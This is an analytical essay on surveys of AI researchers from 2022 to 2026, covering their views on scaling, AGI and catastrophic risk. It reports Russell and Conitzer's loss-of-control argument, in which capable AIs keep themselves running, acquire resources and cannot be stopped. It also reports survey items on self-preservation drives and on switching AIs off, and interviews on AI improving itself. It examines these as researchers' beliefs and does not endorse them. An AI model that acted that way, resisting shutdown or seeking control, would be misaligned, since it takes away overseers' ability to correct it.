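The catastrophe statement comes closer to measuring fear, but respondents read it in different ways. Some thought it ridiculous because nobody would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons. Others imagined a system with a minor role in an early-warning network making a mistake at a tense moment. Neither scenario requires AGI, and the second requires only an unreliable system. "Plausible" can also mean anything from barely possible to likely. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had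 been milder than all-out nuclear war, so the 36 percent figure probably understates how many were seriously worried about AI's effects.

Some respondents found a catastrophe plausible but were still optimistic about NLP research. Of those who expected the research to have a good effect on the world in future, 32 percent found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60 percent of those who did not expect a good effect.

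The paper does not report how the people who believed in scaling answered the catastrophe statement. It charts the correlations between all the statements, but only as colours, without numbers. A table in the 2022 version lists the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28. The scaling and catastrophe statements came from different parts, and the pair is not on the list, so the correlation between them can't have been much stronger than 0.28 in either direction, which is at most a modest link.

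Even a direct comparison would have been imprecise. About 56 of the 327 respondents believed in scaling, and if 36 percent of them had found a catastrophe plausible, the margin of error would have been roughly 13 percentage points each way. The team published its results online, with breakdowns by demographic group, but had promised to keep individual responses private, so outsiders can't calculate the comparison from the raw answers.

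Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that finds sets of answers that tend to vary together. The largest set, which they labelled "scaling maximalism", combined the belief that language models can understand language with a lack of worry about scale or carbon. The second combined concern about AGI with the belief that it was getting closer. The answer about catastrophe was not among the five that contributed most to either set. It appeared in a third set, "deep learning pessimism", together with the opinions that most NLP research is of dubious value and that the field's future impact won't be good.

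That fits the idea that some people feared AI because they thought it was badly made, but the evidence is thin. The third set accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variation, and the method is designed to produce uncorrelated sets. The four statements on AGI and major risks, including the one on catastrophe, were all positively correlated, so people who saw progress toward AGI were somewhat more inclined to find a catastrophe plausible. The sample could have included both worry about badly made AI and worry about progress toward AGI.

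### Whether the scaling statement has come true

The survey recorded what researchers believed when GPT-3 and PaLM were the leading examples of large models. In the 2023 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues already wondered whether opinions had changed. They noted that some researchers saw GPT-4 as a step toward AGI, that training on more data had brought further gains, and that the best models used new techniques such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model with AI feedback guided by written principles.

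Those new techniques make the statement hard to judge. Anyone judging it would first have to list the techniques that counted as established in mid-2022. Predicting text with a large network clearly belongs on the list. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning came later, and whether it counts is the same dispute that arose over o3. They would also need a list of important problems and a standard for "practically" solving each one.

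The cleanest test would be to run a training recipe from 2022 with today's computing power and data and see which problems remained. Laboratories have little reason to pay for this when newer recipes do better for the same money. Even a failure today would not refute the statement, because it allows for resources that might exist at any time this century.

Some of the other predictions will be easier to check. The one about the most-cited systems can be checked in 2030. Thirty percent of respondents expected an "NLP winter" by 2032, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak.

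### Surveys since 2022

The team does not appear to have repeated the survey. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) compares its sample with those of five recent surveys of the NLP community, and the original is the only one of the five from Michael's team. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI, but that survey used a different statement and a different group of people.

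The closest thing to a follow-up is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), which surveyed 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. About 71 percent disagreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 60 percent disagreed that future systems built on similar technology will be. The roughly 40 percent who thought future systems would be intelligent is well above the 17 percent of 2022, but the two figures can't show a trend because the questions differed. "Similar technology" is looser than the 2022 survey's "established existing techniques", and a system could solve every practical language problem without persuading anyone that it was intelligent.

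Højer and colleagues do see one change. In 2022, respondents split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. In the later survey, only about a third listed understanding among the things that current systems lack. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because respondents seem to have been reluctant to tick items on that list. Nearly half didn't tick "embodiment", although ChatGPT has no body.

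Some researchers still complain about the field's dependence on large models. In a July 2026 keynote at the ACL's annual meeting, summarised in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, the linguist Philip Resnik argued that the commercial success of language models had deprived the field of its "scientific pluralism", and that reliance on methods that need enormous resources had stopped the usual swings between rival approaches. If he is right, the 61 percent who expected linguistics or cognitive science to shape a leading system by 2030 will probably turn out to be wrong.

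## The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence

Michael and colleagues had surveyed only specialists in language. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for the whole field, published the views of a broader group. 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, a result that soon became a standard argument against scaling. Some news reports said that 76 percent of 475 researchers had given up on language models, but the question was about current approaches in general, and probably far fewer than 475 people answered it.

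### The panel and its survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM, the association's president at the time, picked 24 experienced researchers to describe where AI research was heading. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Their report, AAAI (2025), has 17 chapters on topics from reasoning and robotics to geopolitics. Each covers the history of its topic, current trends and open problems, and then summarises what survey respondents thought. Another 15 people helped with particular chapters, including Yoshua Bengio and Google's Peter Norvig, who contributed to the one on AGI. Rossi announced the report at the association's annual conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

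The survey had 475 respondents. Of these, 67 percent were mainly affiliated with universities and 19 percent with corporate research, and about 20 percent were students. Just over half were in North America, with about a fifth each in Asia and Europe. Rossi wrote that she wanted the opinion of the "entire AAAI community", but her introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so there is no response rate to compare with the 15 percent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The community is certainly far larger than 475. When Association Adviser interviewed AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, for *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), the interviewer put attendance at the 2026 conference at 10,000. Ellison told the interviewer that the report was unfinished and that AAAI planned to add chapters.

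This community differs from the one that Grace's team surveyed. It includes people who work on logic, planning and constraint solving, older branches of AI that use explicit rules and symbols and often come with guarantees of correctness. These researchers are well placed to notice what neural networks do badly, and they may also feel overlooked. The chairs of the reasoning chapter say that formal methods are "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI, and think their successes may need publicising.

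All respondents answered before March 2025, when reasoning models were new. In the chapter on factuality, Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia noted that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly answered fewer than half of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

### The wording, and what journalists made of it

According to the AGI chapter, 76 percent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The panel took this as doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient.

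Those two phrases differ in scope. Machine learning includes language models, but also image recognition, systems that teach themselves games, and robots that learn by trial and error. "Current AI approaches" could include more, since the same report has a chapter on logic solvers. A respondent who was thinking only of ChatGPT and its rivals answered a narrower question than one who took the words literally, and the total doesn't show how many respondents read the question each way.

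Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the survey question as being about scaling up large language models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* made the same change in its headline, though its text referred to existing AI systems. Fortune (2025) kept the survey's wording almost intact but presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

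Despite this substitution, the survey result supports LeCun's remark, because someone who doubts that scaling any current approach will produce AGI should also doubt that scaling language models alone will. But the substitution makes the doubt look narrower than it was. A reader of Live Science could conclude that researchers had singled out language models and had more faith in scaling something else.

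"Dead end" is a worse distortion because it implies that researchers would have to turn back. The phrase appears in the headlines of Live Science's article and Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, although the text of Landymore's article keeps the phrase "current AI approaches". A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect language models to make up most of an eventual AGI, with one or two important parts added. Many of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 held a similar view.

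Readers also got different definitions of AGI. Live Science described it as systems that learn as effectively as people or better, and Landymore as general-purpose AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. By some measures, a model can meet the second definition but not the first, for instance if it performs very well after reading far more text than any person could. Rossi is wary of the term. *Beyond big models*, an article by Brodsky on IBM's website, quotes her as saying that "different people mean different things" by it.

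### How many people answered

Live Science and TechSpot applied the 76 percent figure to all 475 respondents, which would be 361 people. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* went further and attributed the scepticism to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which merges the respondents with Rossi's panel of 24.

But respondents chose which themes to answer, and most themes for which a number is available drew only about a third of them. AAAI gives the share of respondents who answered for reasoning, embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) and hype, the last in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. For two more themes, the number can be worked out from percentages given to two decimal places. In the agents chapter, 29.34 and 68.86 percent match 49 and 115 people out of 167. In the ethics and safety chapter, 58.75 and 49.38 percent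 match 94 and 79 out of 160.

| Theme | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | just over 55% | 262 |
| Perception and reality | 36% | 171 |
| Agents | 35% | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34% | 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 147 |

It is unclear how many people chose the AGI theme. About 199 people doubted that scaling would work if the theme was as popular as reasoning, or about 112 if it drew as few people as embodied AI. AGI may have been more popular than any of these themes, but the number of doubters would reach 361 only if every respondent had chosen it.

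In a random sample, 76 percent would indicate a clear majority even if fewer people had answered. The margin of error would be about 7 points either way for 147 people and about 5 for 262. But the sample wasn't random. People chose whether to take part in the survey and then whether to answer questions about AGI. AAAI warns about this second choice in its chapters on embodied AI and on perception, and the same caution applies to AGI.

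The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Researchers who consider AGI a meaningful goal may have been more likely to choose the theme, in which case the share of sceptics in the whole community would be higher than 76 percent. Or the theme may have attracted people who were tired of hearing about AGI. The hype theme probably attracted people who were tired of hype, and 79 percent of those who answered it disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality.

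The summaries also contain some errors. The hype chapter gives 59 percent as the share who favoured a public repository of predictions about AI, but the same line breaks this down into 40 percent who agreed and 29 percent who strongly agreed, which adds up to 69. It would be unwise to read much into a difference of a few points anywhere in this survey.

### What respondents thought was missing

In the reasoning theme, respondents estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic techniques work on explicit statements and rules, as a logic solver does. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent (about 162 people) put the minimum at half or more.

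The Decoder called this a strong consensus, but the other figures make it look weaker. A quarter (24.8 percent) said 75 percent or more, and 38.2 percent said 25 percent or less. Since nobody falls between 25 and 50, respondents must have picked from a short list of options, and the remaining 37 percent seem to have picked 50. Excluding them, the low answers outnumber the high ones. People who are unsure often choose a middle option, as the predictions in the 2022 survey showed.

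The meaning of "half" is also unclear. Kautz's chapter lists calculators, databases and formal planning systems among the tools that generative AI already uses to check facts. If a language model writes a program, runs it and reports the result, most of the computation may take place in the neural network, but the step that guarantees the right answer is symbolic. One researcher could say that such a system already meets the requirement, and another that it is still a language model using a tool. When respondents chose the properties a process needs to count as reasoning, only 23.7 percent included the use of a formal system and solver. Many of them must therefore have wanted symbolic techniques for some purpose other than making AI's reasoning formal.

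Others favored changing the neural networks themselves. Among respondents to the questions on factuality, 73 percent rated research on new neural-network architectures as important or very important for making AI more factual, slightly more than for any other approach listed. For trustworthiness, the figure was 77 percent. These answers are stronger evidence than those about symbolic AI that respondents see today's architecture as the problem, though someone can want a better architecture without believing that the current one has reached its limit. About 60 percent disagreed that either problem would soon be solved.

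The Decoder lists long-term planning, continual learning and a basic understanding of the real world among the skills that current systems still lack. All three are among the five limits that critics name most often. Rossi's list, in Brodsky's article, has more to do with reliability. She said that some models could solve gold-medal problems from the mathematics Olympiad but fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do, and she took this as a sign that they predict without understanding. Her remedy is a hybrid in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks it. IBM, her employer, has a research project on this.

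The complaint about arithmetic is the easiest of these to fix, because a model can use a calculator. The complaint about the physical world is more fundamental. The chapter on embodied AI, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, argues that a system that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things tend to occur together, while an agent that can act can find out what causes what by intervening and seeing what happens. The chapter adds that a body is sufficient for this but not strictly necessary, which leaves room for an agent that experiments in simulation or on a computer.

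The same chapter shows that researchers can doubt scaling and still think AGI is possible. It concludes that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for an agent with human-level performance across many tasks, and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building one.

### Caution in the same community

The AGI theme also included questions on policy. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 percent of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly. TechSpot reports that 82 percent thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies develop it, and that 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms are in place.

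None of these results measures fear of catastrophe. Respondents might put risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI because it frightens them, but also because they think it is far away or too vague a goal that distracts from useful work. Support for public ownership may reflect worry about a few companies becoming too powerful, which would be a problem even if AGI always did what its owners wanted. Respondents who opposed a halt are not necessarily complacent, because they could reject "full" control as too demanding a condition and still want strict regulation.

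The ethics and safety chapter deals more directly with risk. Its chairs were Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who doubts that scaling will be enough. They set out the case for expecting people to lose control of machines if the machines become generally more capable than people. People are bad at specifying exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, so the machines would very likely pursue goals that differ from ours. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, so people would be unable to stop it.

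This argument does not mention language models and would apply to any method that produced machines of that ability. A sceptic about scaling can use it to conclude that the danger is further off, but only if the missing pieces are hard to find. The chapter's criticism of present methods also makes it harder to see technical weakness as reassuring. Conitzer and Russell describe today's approaches to alignment (making AI systems do what people really want) as "extremely brittle", and that kind of weakness makes a system less safe at any given level of ability.

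Respondents to this theme were mostly concerned with near-term problems. Three quarters named misinformation as one of the most pressing ethical challenges, 59 percent named privacy, and 49 percent named responsibility. Sixty-one percent considered regulation a key strategy, and 56 percent thought that researchers who study immediate harms and those who study long-term harms should coordinate better.

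Conitzer and Russell also note that AI went through several funding "winters" after researchers had promised too much, and that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. That habit could make a researcher dismissive of both AGI forecasts and extinction scenarios. Doubt about scaling would then correlate with low concern about risk even if neither had caused the other. They add that the norm against speculation has weakened, and that a good number of leading academics have signed statements such as the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

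The AAAI totals don't show whether such a link exists, but they do put a minimum on how many respondents held both views. In the two AGI questions, 76 percent doubted scaling and 77 percent put the balance of risk and benefit first. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53 percent did both (76 + 77 − 100), so at least about 70 percent of the doubters chose the more cautious priority.

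The published totals are consistent with people who doubted scaling being either less cautious than the other respondents or far more cautious. With the smallest possible overlap between doubting scaling and choosing caution, 70 percent of the doubters and all of the others chose caution. With the largest, all of the doubters did, and only about 4 percent of the others. For the ethics theme, even a minimum overlap can't be calculated, because its 160 or so respondents may have been largely different people from those who answered about AGI.

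The panel has since returned to AGI in its first video discussion (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). Rossi moderated, and the speakers were Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Holger Hoos, who had co-chaired the chapter on reasoning.

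## A 2025 survey that asked about both current methods and catastrophic risk

The AAAI totals couldn't show whether people who doubt current methods worry less about catastrophe. Severin Field, a researcher at the University of Louisville, put both subjects to the same people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he asked AI researchers and engineers to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and another was that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

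### Who answered

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, or about 10 percent. Most of the people he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS. He added around 100 PhD students in machine learning, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where he was a fellow. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship. He did the work as a summer project and released the paper in January 2025, so the answers predate nearly all of today's reasoning models.

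He defined AGI as systems that are "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. The definition comes from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI. A system could do most office work competently and still not meet this definition.

The statements came from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates presented AI researchers with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to pick out their main objections, then reworded the top nine as statements.

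Although 111 people responded, the published table of beliefs seems to cover only 83. All nine percentages and all nine overall averages fit that number, and so does the significance level of a correlation reported elsewhere in the paper. Field presumably left out people who didn't finish. The group averages suggest that the table includes seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry. The average of seven whole-number ratings must be a multiple of one seventh, and all the safety researchers' averages fit that pattern (3.57 is 25/7 and 1.57 is 11/7, rounded). The industry averages are all multiples of one fourteenth.

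| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety (about 7) | Academic (about 55) | Industry (about 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
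| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

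Field's finding that 27 percent believed in existing paradigms is in line with AAAI's finding that 76 percent doubted scaling, but the two surveys defined AGI differently. Field's respondents could also choose a neutral answer, so the 73 percent who did not agree weren't all doubters.

### Seven people

The safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods and were the least likely to call the risks overstated. The industry group was the opposite on both questions, and academics fell in between. So the groups with more faith in current methods were, on average, also more concerned about catastrophe.

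Most of that pattern comes from the safety column. Academics and industry researchers differed by only 0.11 on existing methods and 0.30 on whether risks are overstated, and differences that small could easily be chance when one of the groups has 14 people. For the safety researchers, a rough standard error for the average on existing methods is

1.18 / √7 ≈ 0.45

where 1.18 is the standard deviation across all respondents, since the paper doesn't give one for each group. That makes the margin of error about a point either way, so the average could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6, on the sceptical side of neutral, to 4.6.

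Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The academics' average has a standard error of about 0.16. The gap between the two groups is 1.17, with a standard error of √(0.45² + 0.16²), or about 0.47, so the gap is 2.5 times its standard error. The gap on whether risks are overstated is about 3.6 times its standard error.

The bigger problem is that these calculations treat the seven as a random sample of safety researchers, when most of them came through one fellowship. They had probably read many of the same things and talked to one another. Someone who thought AGI was a century away, or harmless, would also have had less reason to spend a summer on AI safety. A fellowship like this selects for both beliefs, so its members could easily hold both even if the two were unrelated among AI researchers in general.

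The totals for the whole sample are more useful. Of the 83 people, 22 agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI and 61 did not, while 64 agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So at least 42 of the 61 (61 + 64 − 83), or about 69 percent, must have agreed that researchers should be concerned.

Agreeing with "should be concerned" doesn't commit a person to much, though. At least 17 of the 36 people who called catastrophic risks overstated also agreed with the statement. They may have thought that the danger was real but exaggerated, or that worrying about it was part of a researcher's job. People can also readily agree that catastrophe deserves concern when a survey suggests it, but never think to mention it unprompted. A team at University College London approached more than 4,000 AI researchers with an open question about their worries, and Karanam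 reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they seemed not to be.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

Field identified two outlooks from the correlations among the nine statements. People with the first, "AI as a controllable tool", tend to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned.

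People with the tool outlook also want AGI sooner. The paper's "timelines" are when respondents want AGI built, not when they expect it. Respondents who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built, although only about six people were in that second group.

Neither outlook, as Field describes it, includes a view on whether current methods will lead to AGI. One person could expect language models to surpass every living scientist and remain obedient tools, while another could expect them to fall short of that but fear an agent built in some other way.

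It is also unclear whether researchers divide into two camps. Beliefs would correlate in the same way if people were spread evenly along a line from one outlook to the other. The academics' averages on the three "tool" statements were all close to 3, which could mean that the academics were split evenly between the two sides or that many were in the middle. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper that models the economic effects of AI catastrophe, cites Field for "two polarized camps", but correlations between beliefs are not enough to support that claim.

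Field's paper doesn't report the most relevant correlation, which is between believing that existing paradigms can produce AGI and calling the risks overstated. The supplementary plots do show how each of these beliefs relates to a third, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. People who held this third belief were less likely to think existing paradigms can produce AGI (a correlation of −0.31) and more likely to call the risks overstated (0.33).

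Judging by the group averages, differences between the professional groups account for a little under a third of the first correlation (−0.31). The rest must come from differences among people who do the same kind of work, so the seven safety researchers alone don't explain the link. But with 83 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.1 and −0.5. Even at −0.31, each belief would explain only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

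The second link follows partly from the wording. "Too far away to be worth worrying about" is a claim about both distance and worry. A respondent who thought AGI was 80 years off but worth preparing for now would have to disagree with it, as would one who expected AGI next year. We would expect people who said AGI wasn't worth worrying about to also tend to think that others worried too much.

It is tempting to join the two links into a chain, in which doubt about current methods makes AGI seem distant and distance makes the risks seem overstated. If that chain were the only connection, the correlation between belief in existing paradigms and calling the risks overstated would be

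−0.31 × 0.33 ≈ −0.10

which is very weak, and with 83 people it would be indistinguishable from zero. But there could be other connections, and the two published correlations hardly restrict the third. Mathematically it could be anything from almost −1 to about +0.8. The survey collected the answers needed to settle this for its own sample, and the paper refers readers to an online repository for the remaining plots.

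Some respondents linked current methods to catastrophic risk in their own words. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one answered the worry with doubt about the method, writing, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought that neural techniques could never produce AGI but warned of a different danger, that people would use AI where it isn't suitable, for instance by letting a neural network drive a car. A third thought the real misconception was to assume that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs".

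Some respondents also brought up scaling when they objected to the reading material Field gave them. One compared a forecast based on repeated tenfold improvements to Ray Kurzweil's old argument that computers would reach human intelligence once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Another pointed out that if Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) continued forever, transistors would end up smaller than the smallest length in physics. Both rejected a warning because they rejected the trend behind it. The paper prints only a selection of comments, so they show that some people reason this way but not how many. Field, Douglas and Krueger later used interviews to study such reasoning in more depth in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

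### Whether sceptics just haven't read the literature

Field's main explanation for the disagreement is that many AI experts don't know the research on AI safety. He asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, also covered in Conitzer and Russell's chapter, that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running. (According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

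People who knew these terms were less likely to have the tool outlook. For example, only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of those who weren't. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* repeats this suggestion as established, saying that the disagreement "follows partly" from differences in exposure to safety arguments.

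These correlations are fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which explains about 5 percent of the variation. The strongest correlation between knowing a safety term and any of the beliefs was −0.30. Familiarity with the terms was almost unrelated to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned.

The seven safety researchers also affect the comparison for scalable oversight. The percentages are consistent with 3 of the 20 people who knew the term thinking AIs can always be turned off, compared with 26 of the 63 who didn't know it (41 percent). None of the safety researchers can have agreed, because a single rating of 4 or more would have pushed their average above 1.29. If all seven knew the term, as seems likely, then 3 of the other 13 people who knew it agreed, or 23 percent. That is still below 41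 percent, but 13 people are too few to establish the difference.

The correlation could also arise because worry leads to familiarity. People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, while people who think the worry is silly have less reason to. The 2023 AI Impacts survey left the same question open about respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. The vocabulary test makes the problem worse because its terms mostly come from writers who were themselves worried, so knowing them is partly a sign of having spent time in that community.

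People can also hold the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Half of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what the term means, although most of them barely knew it. A sceptic could also argue that safety researchers may worry because they don't understand the technology well enough, since they knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. The data support that explanation about as well as they support Field's.

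Field's study included an experiment that could have helped separate cause from effect. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings, by Russell, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents liked Russell's text best. Concern rose slightly overall, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

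If sceptics simply hadn't come across the arguments, reading them should have made some difference. Field takes the result as a sign that people have coherent worldviews that are hard to shift, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that they are just missing information. But the reading took less than five minutes and each text had only about 22 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

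In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also summarised Russell's argument about badly specified goals before asking respondents what they thought of it. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many researchers seem to accept the argument without making it a priority.

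A longer event had a clearer effect on a very different audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

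So exposure to the arguments can raise concern, at least for an hour or so after a persuasive talk. But the audience had chosen to come, and its median estimate was already around 50 percent. There was no comparison group, some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than people who didn't. This suggests that familiarity isn't a main cause of concern, although a link that exists elsewhere might not show up in an audience that was already so worried. After the talk, the people who had known the most beforehand tended to give lower estimates than the newcomers.

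## Interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, 2025

In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about whether AI will take over the work of AI researchers and what would happen if it did. Field and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

Automating AI research is a narrower subject than AGI, but it matters to the debate about scaling because an AI system that could do AI research might find whatever today's models lack. It might also start a feedback loop in which each system builds a better one faster than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if the growth keeps accelerating.

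### Who took part

The team invited 182 researchers, and about 14 percent agreed. Seven worked at what the team called "frontier" AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

Field found seven participants through published papers, including some that argued for or against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a Berkeley programme that trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study. He asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. This is a good way to collect a range of arguments, but it doesn't reliably show how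 common each one is. Researchers who find the topic silly also had little reason to agree to an hour-long interview.

Field tagged recurring ideas in the transcripts himself, and no second person checked his tags. The team used Claude to sort participants into broad positions, such as seeing a clear path or major obstacles. Claude was given one anonymised transcript at a time and could also label a position unclear. The sample prompt in the paper included the type of organisation the participant worked for. If the other prompts did too, Claude may have classified ambiguous transcripts from academics partly by the views it associates with academics, including when judging whether they saw obstacles.

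### A clear path or a missing breakthrough

Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same progression: AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project under human direction, and finally runs whole projects alone. Participants disagreed about whether there is a major obstacle to the last stage. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 21 gave a clear answer, and 12 of those expected "scaling" trends to continue until AI can match human AI researchers.

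Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path forward through incremental improvement. Academics were more divided and more often named obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. The four people who had left frontier companies had mixed views.

"Scaling" only loosely describes what the first group expected. One of the fullest descriptions of the clear path came from a professor, who imagined AI searching through the many design decisions that go into a model and improving them one after another, given enough computing power. Someone could expect that search both to succeed and to replace much of today's method.

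The groups were also small. The paper's chart of these answers covers 22 people, including six at frontier companies and seven academics, but the text has no breakdown of the answers by group. For example, five of the six company researchers and three of the seven academics might have seen a clear path. If employers made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 18 percent of the time.

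Other studies have not found a clear division. In Field's earlier survey, academics and people in industry gave almost the same average answer about existing methods. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, found no discernible differences between professional groups in the institute's large panel of experts. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at five leading AI companies, so the average could easily have hidden a view specific to those companies.

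### What might be missing

Computing power came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews and data in five, counting interviews with people who weren't sceptics. Some researchers saw the supply of computing power as an engineering problem that further scaling would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. One company researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling" of self-improvement.

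In 15 interviews, participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas. Both optimists and sceptics made this distinction, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder.

This is partly because good ideas are hard to reward in reinforcement learning. Field points out that there is no answer key for which scientific hypotheses will prove fruitful, and even veteran researchers can't reliably predict which ones will. A PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Two participants thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad. A company researcher thought this ability was the threshold for self-improvement, because once a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, progress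 is no longer limited by human time.

The same PhD student didn't think current language models could produce "groundbreaking" ideas, but still expected AI to find significantly more efficient pretraining methods within one or two years.

The most concrete milestone participants named was a 40-hour time horizon, meaning that an AI system could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a full working week. One company researcher assumed that the horizon would double every four months and guessed that 40 hours was five doublings away, which implies a horizon of about five hours in May 2026 and 40 hours in spring 2027. The best models had reached about 12 hours by May 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), so progress was faster than this forecast.

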